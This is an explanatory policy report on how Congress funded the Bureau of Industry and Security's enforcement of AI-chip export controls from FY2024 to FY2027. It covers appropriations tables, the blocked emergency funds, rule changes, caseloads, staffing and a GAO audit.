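# Congressional funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security's AI-chip export enforcement, FY2024–FY2026

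## What does BIS do about AI-chip exports, and how does Congress fund it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and issues licences to export them. Since October 2022 these controls have covered the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and the servers built around them. Exporters generally need a BIS licence to send such chips to China, and deliberately breaking the controls is a federal crime.

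Congress funds the bureau through one yearly appropriation, which was $191 million in fiscal year (FY) 2024 (1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024). Besides AI-chip controls, this money pays for controls on exports to Russia, firearms licences and the investigations behind new tariffs. The budget has no separate line for AI chips, so any figure for that spending is an estimate.

### Who does what inside the bureau

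BIS has three parts, and its budget is divided among them, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). One of them, Export Administration, writes the rules and handles licence applications. The departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications. Each recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action, and a formal process settles disagreements.

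Export Enforcement looks for and pursues violations. Its special agents, based in the United States, are criminal investigators with law enforcement powers. Its analysts decide which foreign buyers to visit, and its export control officers, stationed abroad, make most of those visits. A small office within the unit enforces a separate law that bars American companies from joining foreign boycotts of Israel.

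The third part, Management and Policy Coordination, contains the bureau's leadership. Since FY2022 it has also included the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which keeps risky foreign technology out of the United States. In January 2025, that office banned imports of certain Chinese and Russian hardware for internet-connected cars. GAO treats this work as a mission separate from export controls, though the office received 57 per cent of the positions BIS gained between FY2013 and FY2024.

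### From a suspicious order to a courtroom

A March 2026 criminal case shows how AI servers can be diverted to China and where BIS might catch them. Prosecutors alleged in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker used a Southeast Asian company as a front. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many were shipped from the United States to Taiwan, then to the company, and then to China in unmarked boxes. These are allegations, and the three defendants are presumed innocent.

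An investigation starts with a lead, such as a red flag in a chip order. The red flags that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published include a recipient whose ordinary business would not need large numbers of advanced chips, and a customer whose address resembles that of a company already on a US restricted list. BIS analysts also search shipping records for suspicious patterns, largely by hand. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined how analysts searched for exports that might reach Russia and Belarus in FY2022 and FY2023. It found analysts sifting millions of records with manual searches and spreadsheets. One looked at transactions 12 months old, while another went back five years. The audit did not cover chips, but it describes the bureau's general procedure.

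If a transaction looks doubtful, BIS can order an end-use check, either before it grants a licence or after the goods have shipped. An analyst picks the target and a supervisor approves it. The analyst then notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy. On site the officer tries to account for the goods and to see whether the buyer is using them as declared. The analyst records the result within five days, and the supervisor settles on one of three ratings:

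- Favourable: the buyer is complying, and BIS takes no further action.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of diversion or another breach. The analyst puts the parties on an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or could not be found. The parties go on the watch list, and the analyst nominates them for the public Unverified List.

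Of the 676 checks in the audit, 544 came out favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The auditors found that analysts did not always open the required lead after an unfavourable result.

A favourable rating reflects only what the officer saw, and advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The defendants in the server case allegedly had thousands of non-working copies of the servers made, and first used them to deceive the manufacturer's own compliance staff. Prosecutors said that before a Commerce Department inspection, when the real servers were already in China, surveillance cameras filmed the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and sticking them on the copies.

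Officials can also stop goods in transit. They can detain a shipment while they determine whether it may leave, or seize it from its owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* lists more than 700 detentions in the previous fiscal year, of goods worth over $313 million, and more than 2,600 seizures. Either step would have been hard on the route alleged in the server case, because the paperwork named a buyer in Southeast Asia when the servers left the United States, and the illegal leg began abroad.

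Special agents then build the case, often with other agencies. Some work from offices of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and the FBI and BIS both took part in the server investigation. The evidence can lead to a civil penalty, a prosecution or both. BIS and Commerce Department lawyers can impose civil fines and bar a company from exporting. The hard-drive maker Seagate received a $300 million civil penalty in April 2023. The Justice Department brings criminal charges. The main charge in the server case, conspiracy to violate the export control law, carries up to 20 years in prison.

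BIS usually takes four to five years to close a case, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases on Russia and Belarus that it opened during the audit period. Penalties are therefore a poor measure of a recent budget, because they mostly reflect the work of agents whom Congress funded years earlier. A single case can also greatly change the annual total. Civil penalties in the year before the FY2026 request came to a little over $6.5 million, about a fiftieth of what Seagate alone had to pay.

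### How the chip rules changed the workload

What agents have to look for depends on the rules, and BIS has rewritten the chip rules many times.

The first set dates from 7 October 2022. It added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the list of goods that BIS controls (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*). It also required licences for items going into Chinese supercomputers or chip factories. As a result, Export Administration had to review a new class of applications, and Export Enforcement had to investigate a new kind of smuggling.

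A second rule, in force from 17 November 2023, changed the performance thresholds and made exporters notify BIS about some chips just below them. Its wider geographic reach mattered more for enforcement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a worldwide licence requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered. Exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore now needed a licence, just as exports to its parent did, so investigators had to trace ownership as well as destination.

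In October 2024 BIS tried to reduce its licensing work by letting approved foreign data centres receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS still has to vet the operator beforehand, and the host country must give assurances about the security of the technology.

The most ambitious plan, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set up tiered licensing for the whole world and controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so it avoided most of the extra work, but confusion followed. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that companies with Chinese headquarters or parents still needed licences wherever they were, because that requirement was older than the abandoned rule (Bureau of Industry and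 Security, 2026).

A rule of 30 September 2025 extended existing restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, which would have multiplied the number of firms to screen. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on certain chips for China and Macau, from presuming that applications would be refused to judging each one on its merits. Lawful sales may weaken the motive to smuggle those chips, but they come with conditions that have to be enforced. The conditions in the Federal Register text include a cap on shipments to China and Macau, at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and a requirement that the recipient screen out unauthorised remote users.

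Remote use of chips was the largest gap left in the export controls. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally import certain chips could therefore use them remotely in a third country. The dispute over closing the gap became public on 13 November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of the Commerce Department's delay, according to the Associated Press's *Bessent blames Lutnick's U.S. Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips* (2026). BIS filed an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November. It attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super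 Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure of computing power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
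- Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the United States.
- BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule adds work for both halves of the bureau. Export Administration gets applications from five more countries, several of them large markets for data centres. Export Enforcement's task changes because officers who visit a data centre can count the servers, but need customer records and network logs to find out who is renting them. The rule also came seven weeks into FY2027, on a schedule unconnected to the budget.

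### How the money reaches BIS

Funding begins with the president's budget request, in which BIS explains what it wants and why. The Appropriations Committees of the House and Senate then each write a Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, which covers BIS along with the Justice Department, NASA and others. The two chambers agree on a single text and the president signs it. An explanatory statement accompanying the final law gives more detailed directions on spending, which agencies normally follow even though they lack the force of the statute.

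Congress does not have to follow the administration's budget request, and often doesn't. For FY2026 the administration requested $67.7 billion for the whole CJS bill, and the Senate committee approved $83.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). BIS was one of the few agencies for which the administration wanted more money. Its $191 million is less than a quarter of one per cent of the bill's FY2025 total.

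When Congress cannot agree on appropriations in time, it passes a continuing resolution, which usually funds agencies at about the previous year's level. Congress funded all of FY2025 this way. The full-year resolution became law on 15 March 2025, nearly halfway through the fiscal year, and held most Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) accounts at their FY2024 amounts.

An agency can also receive less money than Congress appropriates. Congress had labelled $20 million of the bureau's FY2024 money as an emergency requirement, which exempts it from spending caps. The FY2025 resolution kept such labels and released the money only if the president also designated all of it as an emergency. On 24 March 2025 the White House budget office designated only $1.441 billion of the $2 billion in emergency funds across the CJS accounts.

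### One account, many jobs

Congress puts the whole BIS appropriation in a single account called "Operations and Administration". The account's legal text provides for "export administration and national security activities" and sets no amount for AI chips or any other product. The bureau's budget documents divide the account by unit, and the FY2024 amounts below come from its FY2026 request.

| Unit | FY2024 | Share | Work on AI chips | Other work on the same money |
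|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement | $86.0 million | 45% | Leads, end-use checks, investigations | Diversion to Russia, weapons programmes, boycott law |
| Export Administration | $74.2 million | 39% | Chip rules, licences, technical evidence | Firearms licences, tariff investigations, foreign-investment reviews |
| Management and Policy Coordination | $30.9 million | 16% | Leadership and policy | Supply-chain rules on cars, drones and telecoms |

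BIS also has substantial work besides AI chips. It took over export licensing for many firearms from the State Department in March 2020 and imposed sweeping export controls on Russia in February 2022. Its Export Administration arm also runs investigations under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president impose tariffs on imports that threaten national security. In FY2025 these investigations covered cars, copper, critical minerals, heavy trucks, timber, medicines, semiconductors and aircraft. A funding increase for Export Administration could therefore go entirely to tariff investigations and have no effect on chip smuggling.

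The $86.0 million for Export Enforcement is therefore the closest figure to a budget for policing AI-chip exports. It is too high because it covers every other controlled product, but it also omits the Export Administration engineers who determine whether an item needed a licence and testify at trial. It also leaves out the work of other agencies, which do much of the investigating. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), which announced charges over AI servers allegedly sent to China, names BIS alongside the FBI and the Pentagon's criminal investigators, whose work is funded from other accounts.

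BIS classifies $54.7 million of Export Enforcement's FY2024 money as defence-related, but that category covers far more than chips. The caseload figures in the request can't be used to estimate the share spent on chips either, because BIS reported its detentions, seizures and penalties there as totals for all goods.

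## How much was requested, and how much did Congress provide?

From FY2024 to FY2026, presidents requested $748.8 million for BIS and Congress appropriated $617.0 million, or 82 per cent of the amount requested. The appropriation was $191 million in both FY2024 and FY2025, then rose to $235 million in FY2026.

The amounts below are in millions of dollars and come from the Congressional Research Service's annual overviews of the CJS bill. The House and Senate columns show committee proposals, which the full chambers did not necessarily vote on. The gap is the request minus the enacted level.

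| Fiscal year | Request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | 222.4 | 191.0 | 191.0 | 191.0 | 31.4 |
| FY2025 | 223.4 | 186.7 | 206.0 | 191.0 | 32.4 |
| FY2026 | 303.0 | 303.0 | 211.0 | 235.0 | 68.0 |

Presidents signed all three laws late, on 9 March 2024, 15 March 2025 and 23 January 2026, so BIS spent about four to six months of each fiscal year without knowing its final budget.

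### FY2024: a freeze after rapid growth

Congress provided the Bureau of Industry and Security with $191.0 million for FY2023. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2024 President's Budget Request* added $16.9 million to cover inflation in the cost of existing programmes and $14.6 million for new work.

Little of the new work concerned smuggling. The largest item was $8.5 million for the office that keeps risky foreign technology out of the United States. Another $6.0 million was for better data systems across the bureau, half of it for Export Enforcement. If Congress had granted the whole request, Export Enforcement would have gained $10.7 million, most of it to cover rising costs.

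Congress granted none of the requested increase. The Senate committee approved $191.0 million for BIS on 13 July 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. A House subcommittee approved its own bill the next day, but the full House Appropriations Committee never took it up. The House figure, also $191.0 million, comes from a later version sent to the Rules Committee.

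Before the freeze, BIS's appropriation grew by more than a third in a single year from its FY2022 level of $141 million. GAO found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between FY2013 and FY2024.

The final law labeled $20 million of BIS's $191 million as emergency spending, which the Senate committee's bill had not done. Congress used the label mainly to work within the cap that the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 had set on ordinary spending. It could keep BIS at $191 million while counting only $171 million against the cap. The label made no practical difference in FY2024, but a year later it gave the White House a way to block the emergency money.

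### FY2025: the same amount, with higher costs

The FY2025 request was almost the same size, at $223.4 million, but its make-up was different. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* lists $18.2 million of inflationary adjustments and proposes equal programme cuts to pay for them. Half of the cuts would have come from a planned secure facility and contract support for the office that handles foreign technology, and the rest from IT and telecoms contracts and surveys of the defence industry.

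That left $32.4 million for new or expanded work:

- $8.9 million to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, none of it in Export Enforcement
- $8.0 million to keep export control officers in Finland and Taiwan and add posts in Central and South America
- $8.0 million for work with allies on export control policy
- $4.0 million for expertise on technologies, markets and trade
- $3.5 million for computer systems

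In July 2024 the House committee approved a cut of $4.3 million, to $186.7 million, while the Senate committee approved an increase, to $206.0 million. House Republicans had resisted increases, arguing that BIS first needed to strengthen its controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could See 10.5% Funding Cut in FY 2025, Senator Says*.

The Senate committee labelled $50 million of its figure as emergency money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). Ordinary funding would therefore have fallen from $171 million to $156 million, and the bureau would have depended more on the president agreeing to release the emergency money.

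Neither bill became law. The full-year continuing resolution of March 2025 repeated the FY2024 amount, including the $20 million with the emergency label.

BIS estimated that its existing programmes would need $209.2 million in FY2025, before any cuts or new work. Congress kept funding flat for a second year at $191 million, which covered 91 per cent of that estimate. To make up the other $18.2 million, BIS would have had to leave jobs empty, trim contracts or put off purchases.

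The $18.2 million estimate probably overstates the effect of prices alone. It equals 9.5 per cent of the budget, in a year when BIS expected a federal pay rise of 2.0 per cent. The estimate covers benefits, rent and service contracts as well as pay, but the same budget line also adds 29 full-time equivalents (years of paid work) without adding any positions. Part of the money therefore seems to pay for a full year of work in jobs that Congress had already approved. The FY2024 request listed the same 29 full-time equivalents alongside its $16.9 million adjustment, so the two adjustments probably overlap and adding them together would exaggerate the loss.

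### The blocked $20 million

Nine days after signing the continuing resolution, President Trump sent Congress a memorandum accepting 16 of the emergency funding designations it had made across the government and rejecting 11, including the one for BIS.

Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the decision illegal. Her office's statement, *Senator Murray Statement on Trump's Sweeping New Illegal Cuts*, put the total withheld at $2.9 billion out of $12.4 billion. The decision cut the BIS budget by 10.5 per cent, which Murray said would weaken US efforts to counter China and Russia. Six Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2025), which oversees export controls, wrote to the White House budget director, Russell Vought, specifically about the BIS money.

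Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025), joined Murray in objecting in a letter to Vought on 27 March. They cited the law's condition that the president designate "all such amounts", which they read to mean that he must designate all of the items or none. They said administrations of both parties, including Trump's first, had read it the same way. Picking among the items would give the president a line-item veto, which the law does not provide.

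The word "all" supports the senators' reading, but that reading alone would not have given BIS the money. If the president must designate all of the emergency money or none of it, and has designated only part, then none of it is legally available. Murray's office accepted this and warned that it put more than $9 billion for other programmes in doubt, including rental assistance. BIS would have received its $20 million only if Trump had then designated the full amount.

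The money was still frozen when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified on the department's budget later in 2025. A lawmaker said at the hearing that the administration was withholding $200 million from the department, according to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. The four Commerce Department items on Murray's list, including the one for BIS, total exactly $200 million.

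The administration almost certainly never released the $20 million. The budget appendix that the White House (2026) published the following spring lists the actual FY2025 appropriation for BIS as $171 million. The entry for the International Trade Administration, a sister agency that lost $50 million in the same decision, shows that amount as blocked and then expired, but the BIS entry omits the $20 million.

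BIS got most of the sum back through a $19 million transfer from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's weather and ocean agency, according to the same entry. The exact amount was $19.1 million, according to OpenOMB's *Operations and Administration*, a public copy of the budget office's spending approval. With the transfer, BIS had $190 million for FY2025, about $1 million less than Congress had voted. NOAA had already lost $100 million of its own emergency money. A letter from Senator Schiff's office (2025) cited both losses in criticizing the administration's handling of NOAA's budget.

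The replacement money had a different purpose. The budget office said the transfer was meant to support the president's "America First Trade Policy", which covers tariffs as well as export controls. Even so, Export Enforcement does not seem to have lost funding. BIS committed about $91 million to the unit in FY2025, the same as in FY2024, though rising costs meant the money bought somewhat less.

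FY2025 funding has three defensible totals, and published comparisons vary depending on which one they use. Congress enacted $191 million, the president's decision reduced that to $171 million, and the transfer raised it to $190 million. The Congressional Research Service's tables show $191 million because they count all emergency money, whether or not the president released it. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) gave the increase in the House's FY2026 bill as $112 million, or $132 million when measured against the $171 million total.

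### FY2026: 39 per cent of the increase

The Trump administration blocked part of the bureau's budget in March 2025, but in May it requested the largest increase in the bureau's history. It asked for $303 million for FY2026, $112 million (59 per cent) more than the enacted level. Of the increase, $106 million was for Export Enforcement, whose budget would have more than doubled, and $6 million was for engineers in Export Administration. The bureau planned to add 245 positions with the money. Unlike the two earlier requests, this one had no separate amount for inflation.

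The House Appropriations Committee agreed to the full $303 million, a year after it had tried to cut the bureau's budget, in a bill that reduced total CJS spending by 2.7 per cent. The committee said in *House Report 119-272* that it was limiting increases to key national interests, including countering China's growing influence.

The Senate committee approved $211 million in July 2025. That was $20 million above the enacted level, or 18 per cent of the increase the administration requested.

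The final law provided $235 million, $24 million more than the Senate's figure and $68 million less than the House's. Congress granted $44 million of the requested $112 million increase, or 39 per cent.

The Congressional Research Service gives no reason for the compromise, but the rest of the bill offers a partial explanation. The president had proposed more money for BIS but $1.7 billion less for the Commerce Department as a whole. Congress rejected most of the cuts. For example, it gave NOAA $6.2 billion instead of the $4.5 billion he had requested. Total CJS spending rose by only 0.2 per cent, so restoring the other programmes left little room for new increases. Still, the $68 million that BIS did not get was less than a tenth of one per cent of the bill, and Congress could have found it by trimming other accounts very slightly.

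The whole reduction came out of Export Enforcement. The table below shows the bureau's FY2024 budget, its FY2026 request, and the White House estimate, made after the law passed, of how BIS would divide the $235 million. The last column shows the FY2027 request. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the White House rounds to the nearest million.

| Unit | FY2024 | FY2026 request | FY2026 estimate | FY2027 request |
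|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement | 86.0 | 192.0 | 122 | 301 |
| Export Administration | 74.2 | 80.2 | 82 | 118 |
| Management and Policy Coordination | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31 | 31 |
| Total | 191.0 | 303.0 | 235 | 450 |

On this estimate, Export Enforcement gained about $36 million, roughly a third of the $106 million the administration sought for it. Export Administration, which runs the tariff investigations as well as licensing, received slightly more than requested. The $36 million is therefore a better starting point for judging the effect on chip smuggling than the $44 million increase in the bureau's total.

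Some of the increase also went to covering the higher costs of existing programmes. BIS had estimated that these programmes would need $209.2 million in FY2025. The FY2026 appropriation exceeded that estimate by $25.8 million, but any further rise in costs during FY2026 would reduce the amount left for growth. The law was enacted with a little over eight months of the fiscal year left, which gave BIS less time to recruit with the new money.

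### FY2027: larger proposals and another late start

The administration requested $450 million for FY2027, which is $215 million, or 91.5 per cent, above the FY2026 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Export Enforcement would receive $179 million of the increase and Export Administration $36 million. The White House's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* links the money both to law enforcement officers and to more tariff investigations under Section 232.

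The proposed legal text would also let BIS spend $180 million of the total with no deadline. That could matter because BIS cannot hire hundreds of people at once, although the White House estimates assume that it would commit the full $450 million within the year.

Congress was more receptive than a year earlier. The House committee's bill matched the $450 million request, and the Senate committee's draft of November 2026 contained $414.2 million. The Senate draft would provide 83 per cent of the requested increase, compared with the 18 per cent the committee supported for FY2026. The difference between the two committees' amounts shrank from $92 million to $35.8 million.

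Congress has enacted neither figure. FY2027 began on 1 October 2026, and the Senate committee was still working from a draft in November, so BIS entered the year without a regular appropriation. Under a continuing resolution at the usual rate, it could spend about $235 million a year, and most of the planned expansion would have to wait for a full-year appropriations law.

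## How many people enforce the controls, and are they enough?

Export Enforcement had 299 funded positions in FY2026, 52 more than in FY2024, to police every product BIS controls. The unit is probably too small. Its agents carry heavy caseloads, and prosecutors allege that one front company bought $2.5 billion of AI servers, many of which ended up in China. But BIS has not shown how many people it would need, and some obstacles to stopping chip smuggling have little to do with staffing.

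### Funded positions and people in post

Export Enforcement grew 44 per cent, from 171 positions in FY2013 to 247 in FY2024, according to GAO. Export Administration gained one position over the same period. Under Secretary Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the figure of 299 for FY2026 in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

In its FY2026 request, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted about 150 criminal investigators among the 247 positions in its enforcement unit. The others include analysts, overseas officers and the staff who enforce the boycott law. The agents work from headquarters, nine field offices, three smaller offices and 18 offices belonging to the FBI and other agencies. A former head of the Los Angeles field office said most field offices had 10 to 12 agents covering several states, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger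 BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025).

At the end of FY2024, 52 of the 585 funded positions across BIS (about 9 per cent) were vacant. GAO found the vacancies "spread evenly" across the bureau's main units, which suggests that Export Enforcement had between 225 and 230 staff.

The gap between positions and actual staffing can be much wider just after a funding increase. In FY2023, when Congress had just raised the bureau's budget by more than a third, Export Enforcement had 247 positions but used 203 full-time equivalents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's FY2025 request. If the bureau filled its FY2026 positions at the same rate, its 299 positions would have yielded about 246 full-time equivalents. New agents also need months of training before they can run cases.

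Figures on departures since January 2025 are poor. Dozens of career officials left US enforcement agencies in the first months of 2025, although lawyers told Export Compliance Daily that this had not necessarily reduced enforcement. Staff turnover at BIS was nearly 20 per cent, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg article that Transport Topics republished as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Turnover includes people whom the bureau replaced, so BIS did not necessarily shrink by a fifth.

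Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department in July 2026 that it had lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, not just BIS, and her letter asked how many people had left the bureau and how many it had replaced. None of these sources gives a separate number for special agents.

Hiring is equally hard to measure. A month after the FY2026 law passed, the head of Export Enforcement told Congress that BIS would make recruitment a priority (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). By June 2026, agents hired that year were already working on cases, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), which doesn't give the number of agents hired.

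### What BIS asked for and what it got

The table compares the staff BIS requested for Export Enforcement with the increase it received. The FY2025 row covers only that year's main enforcement proposal.

| | Extra money | Extra positions | Special agents | Overseas officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 request | $8 million | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| FY2026 request | $106 million | 226 | 193 | 18 |
| FY2026 outcome | about $36 million | 52 | 39 at most | about 13 |
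| FY2027 request | $179 million | 370 | 290 | about 40 |

The $8 million FY2025 proposal would have paid for four export control officers and two analysts. BIS had opened the posts in Finland and Taiwan temporarily, with emergency money for Ukraine. The proposal included $3 million for contracts and equipment, such as body armour, forensic computers and software to screen licence applicants against the bureau's watch list.

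BIS warned that without this increase it would have to abandon the posts in Finland and Taiwan. Congress did not provide the money, but a year later the bureau's list of overseas posts still included Helsinki and Taipei. BIS evidently found another way to pay for them, so its warnings about what will happen if Congress refuses a request warrant some caution.

The FY2026 request would have more than doubled the number of agents and raised the number of overseas officers from 12 to 30. The unit received about 34 per cent of the extra money and 23 per cent of the extra positions.

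Higher running costs probably explain most of the difference between those two percentages. The request came to about $469,000 per new position, including equipment and other costs. At that rate, 52 positions would cost just over $24 million, leaving almost $12 million of the increase for BIS's existing staff and contracts.

BIS seems to have favoured overseas posts. Kessler put the number of enforcement officials abroad in FY2026 at 25, compared with 12 officers in the previous year's request. If the two figures count the same kinds of staff, BIS got 13 of the 18 overseas posts it wanted. That would leave at most 39 new positions for agents and analysts in the United States, whereas BIS had asked for 193 agents alone.

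The starting figure of 12 is uncertain. Kamlager-Dove's (2026) proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* gives a count of 11 officers in 2025 and would require at least 30. BIS may have reached 12 by including an analyst in Ottawa, whom its FY2025 request had listed separately from the officers. According to the amendment, individual officers often cover several countries, and dozens of countries have no assigned officer.

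For FY2027, BIS wants 290 more agents and 23 support specialists at a cost of nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Together with 57 analysts, they would bring Export Enforcement to 669 positions. Kessler told the committee that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

### How heavy is the caseload?

The bureau's main evidence that it needs more agents is the number of cases each one handles. One passage in its FY2026 request puts the average at 26 cases per agent, plus 19 leads that have not yet become cases. Another puts it at 23 per field agent, compared with the 6 to 10 typically handled by agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) who work on similar export matters.

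The request doesn't explain why the two averages, 23 and 26, differ, or what counts as a case. The averages may cover different groups of agents or different dates. By either average, a BIS agent has two to four times as many cases as an FBI or HSI agent.

The comparison is better than one with all FBI agents would be, because it is limited to people who investigate illegal exports. Even so, the cases may differ in three ways:

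- BIS agents work on civil cases as well as criminal ones. A company that reports its own minor violation takes much less work than a smuggling ring.
- Agencies often investigate together. If the FBI and BIS both count the server investigation, each has one case, but they share the work.
- The averages count open cases, including those waiting for a court, a foreign government or a laboratory. An agency that is slow to close files will show a higher caseload even if it receives no more work.

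A rough calculation suggests that most of the bureau's closed cases end with a warning letter or no action. It assumes that a case stays open for four to five years, so an agent with 23 open cases would close about five a year, and 150 agents would close roughly 750. By comparison, in FY2023 BIS and the Justice Department obtained a record 67 criminal convictions, and BIS issued six administrative orders in its own cases.

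The workload is still real, because agents have to examine weak leads to find the serious ones. Even if half of the 23 cases needed almost no work, the rest would exceed the top of the FBI and HSI range. The ratio is good evidence that BIS agents are stretched, but it can't be used to determine how many more agents Congress should fund.

BIS said that 193 extra agents would cut the average to between 6 and 10 cases per agent. Its own figures barely support this. If 150 agents have 23 cases each, there are 3,450 cases in total, and 343 agents would have about 10 each. If the 150 agents have 26 cases each, 343 agents would have more than 11 each. Even with the lower total of 3,450 cases, BIS would need about 575 agents to reach an average of six.

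The calculation also assumes that new agents would only take over existing cases, but BIS wanted them to find violations the unit was missing, which would create new cases. The average caseload might then fall only slightly even if enforcement improved greatly. BIS could also lower the average by ignoring more leads, so a lower caseload is a flawed target.

The increase BIS received makes a modest difference. If all 39 remaining positions went to agents, the average would fall from 23 cases per agent to about 18.

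### The GAO audit

From February 2024 to June 2025, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the bureau's staffing at the request of Senator Chuck Schumer. It analysed funding and staffing from FY2013 to FY2024, read the budget requests for FY2015 to FY2025, and interviewed officials at BIS and the departments that review licences. It also compared the bureau's planning with the federal government's guide to workforce planning.

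The auditors found that the BIS budget grew by $97 million over the period, an increase of 104 per cent, or 52 per cent after inflation. About $58 million of the growth came in FY2022 and FY2023, including $22 million of emergency money for Ukraine. BIS used some of that to create 57 temporary positions, and later moved 26 of the temporary staff into vacant permanent jobs in Export Enforcement.

Most measures of workload grew too:

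| Measure | FY2013 | FY2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Preventive actions and cases leading to charges | 1,403 | 1,846 | +32% |

Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to foreign parties named on the Entity List. Some other work declined; requests to classify products, for example, fell by a third.

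These figures give little evidence that enforcement work outgrew the staff. End-use checks rose by 46 per cent and Export Enforcement's positions by 44 per cent, so checks per position hardly changed. However, the table covers only the work BIS did, which depends partly on how many people it had, and leaves out suspicious shipments that nobody had time to examine. GAO similarly criticised the measures for leaving out how long each task takes and how many people it needs.

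BIS last wrote a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. The plan was supposed to guide its budgets from FY2018 to FY2022, but GAO found no mention of it in the budget requests for those years. BIS officials could not say whether anyone had used it, because the employees involved had left. They said unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

In March 2024, a new BIS assessment called for more enforcement staff and technical experts. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model to calculate the numbers, but when GAO asked for the analysis, BIS sent material that did not include the model. BIS also gave GAO no documents showing how it had arrived at the number of positions in its annual requests.

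The audit covered requests only through FY2025, but the FY2026 request has a similar weakness. Export Administration had 33 engineers and other technical staff supporting about 150 investigators, a ratio BIS gave as one to five. BIS asked for 19 more technical staff to keep "a similar personnel ratio" after adding 193 agents. The ratio would have been about one to 6.6, and keeping it at one to five would have taken about 36 new staff. Without enough technical staff, agents could have waited longer for the technical findings they need to bring charges.

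GAO also found that the Defense, Energy and State departments could not easily see all the information BIS held about licence applicants. Defense officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed agreed conditions. The first of GAO's four recommendations was to write a long-term workforce plan.

The Commerce Department agreed with all four, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and in May 2026 it had no progress to report on the workforce plan. By then the administration had asked Congress, for the second year running, to more than double Export Enforcement.

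### How much smuggling is there?

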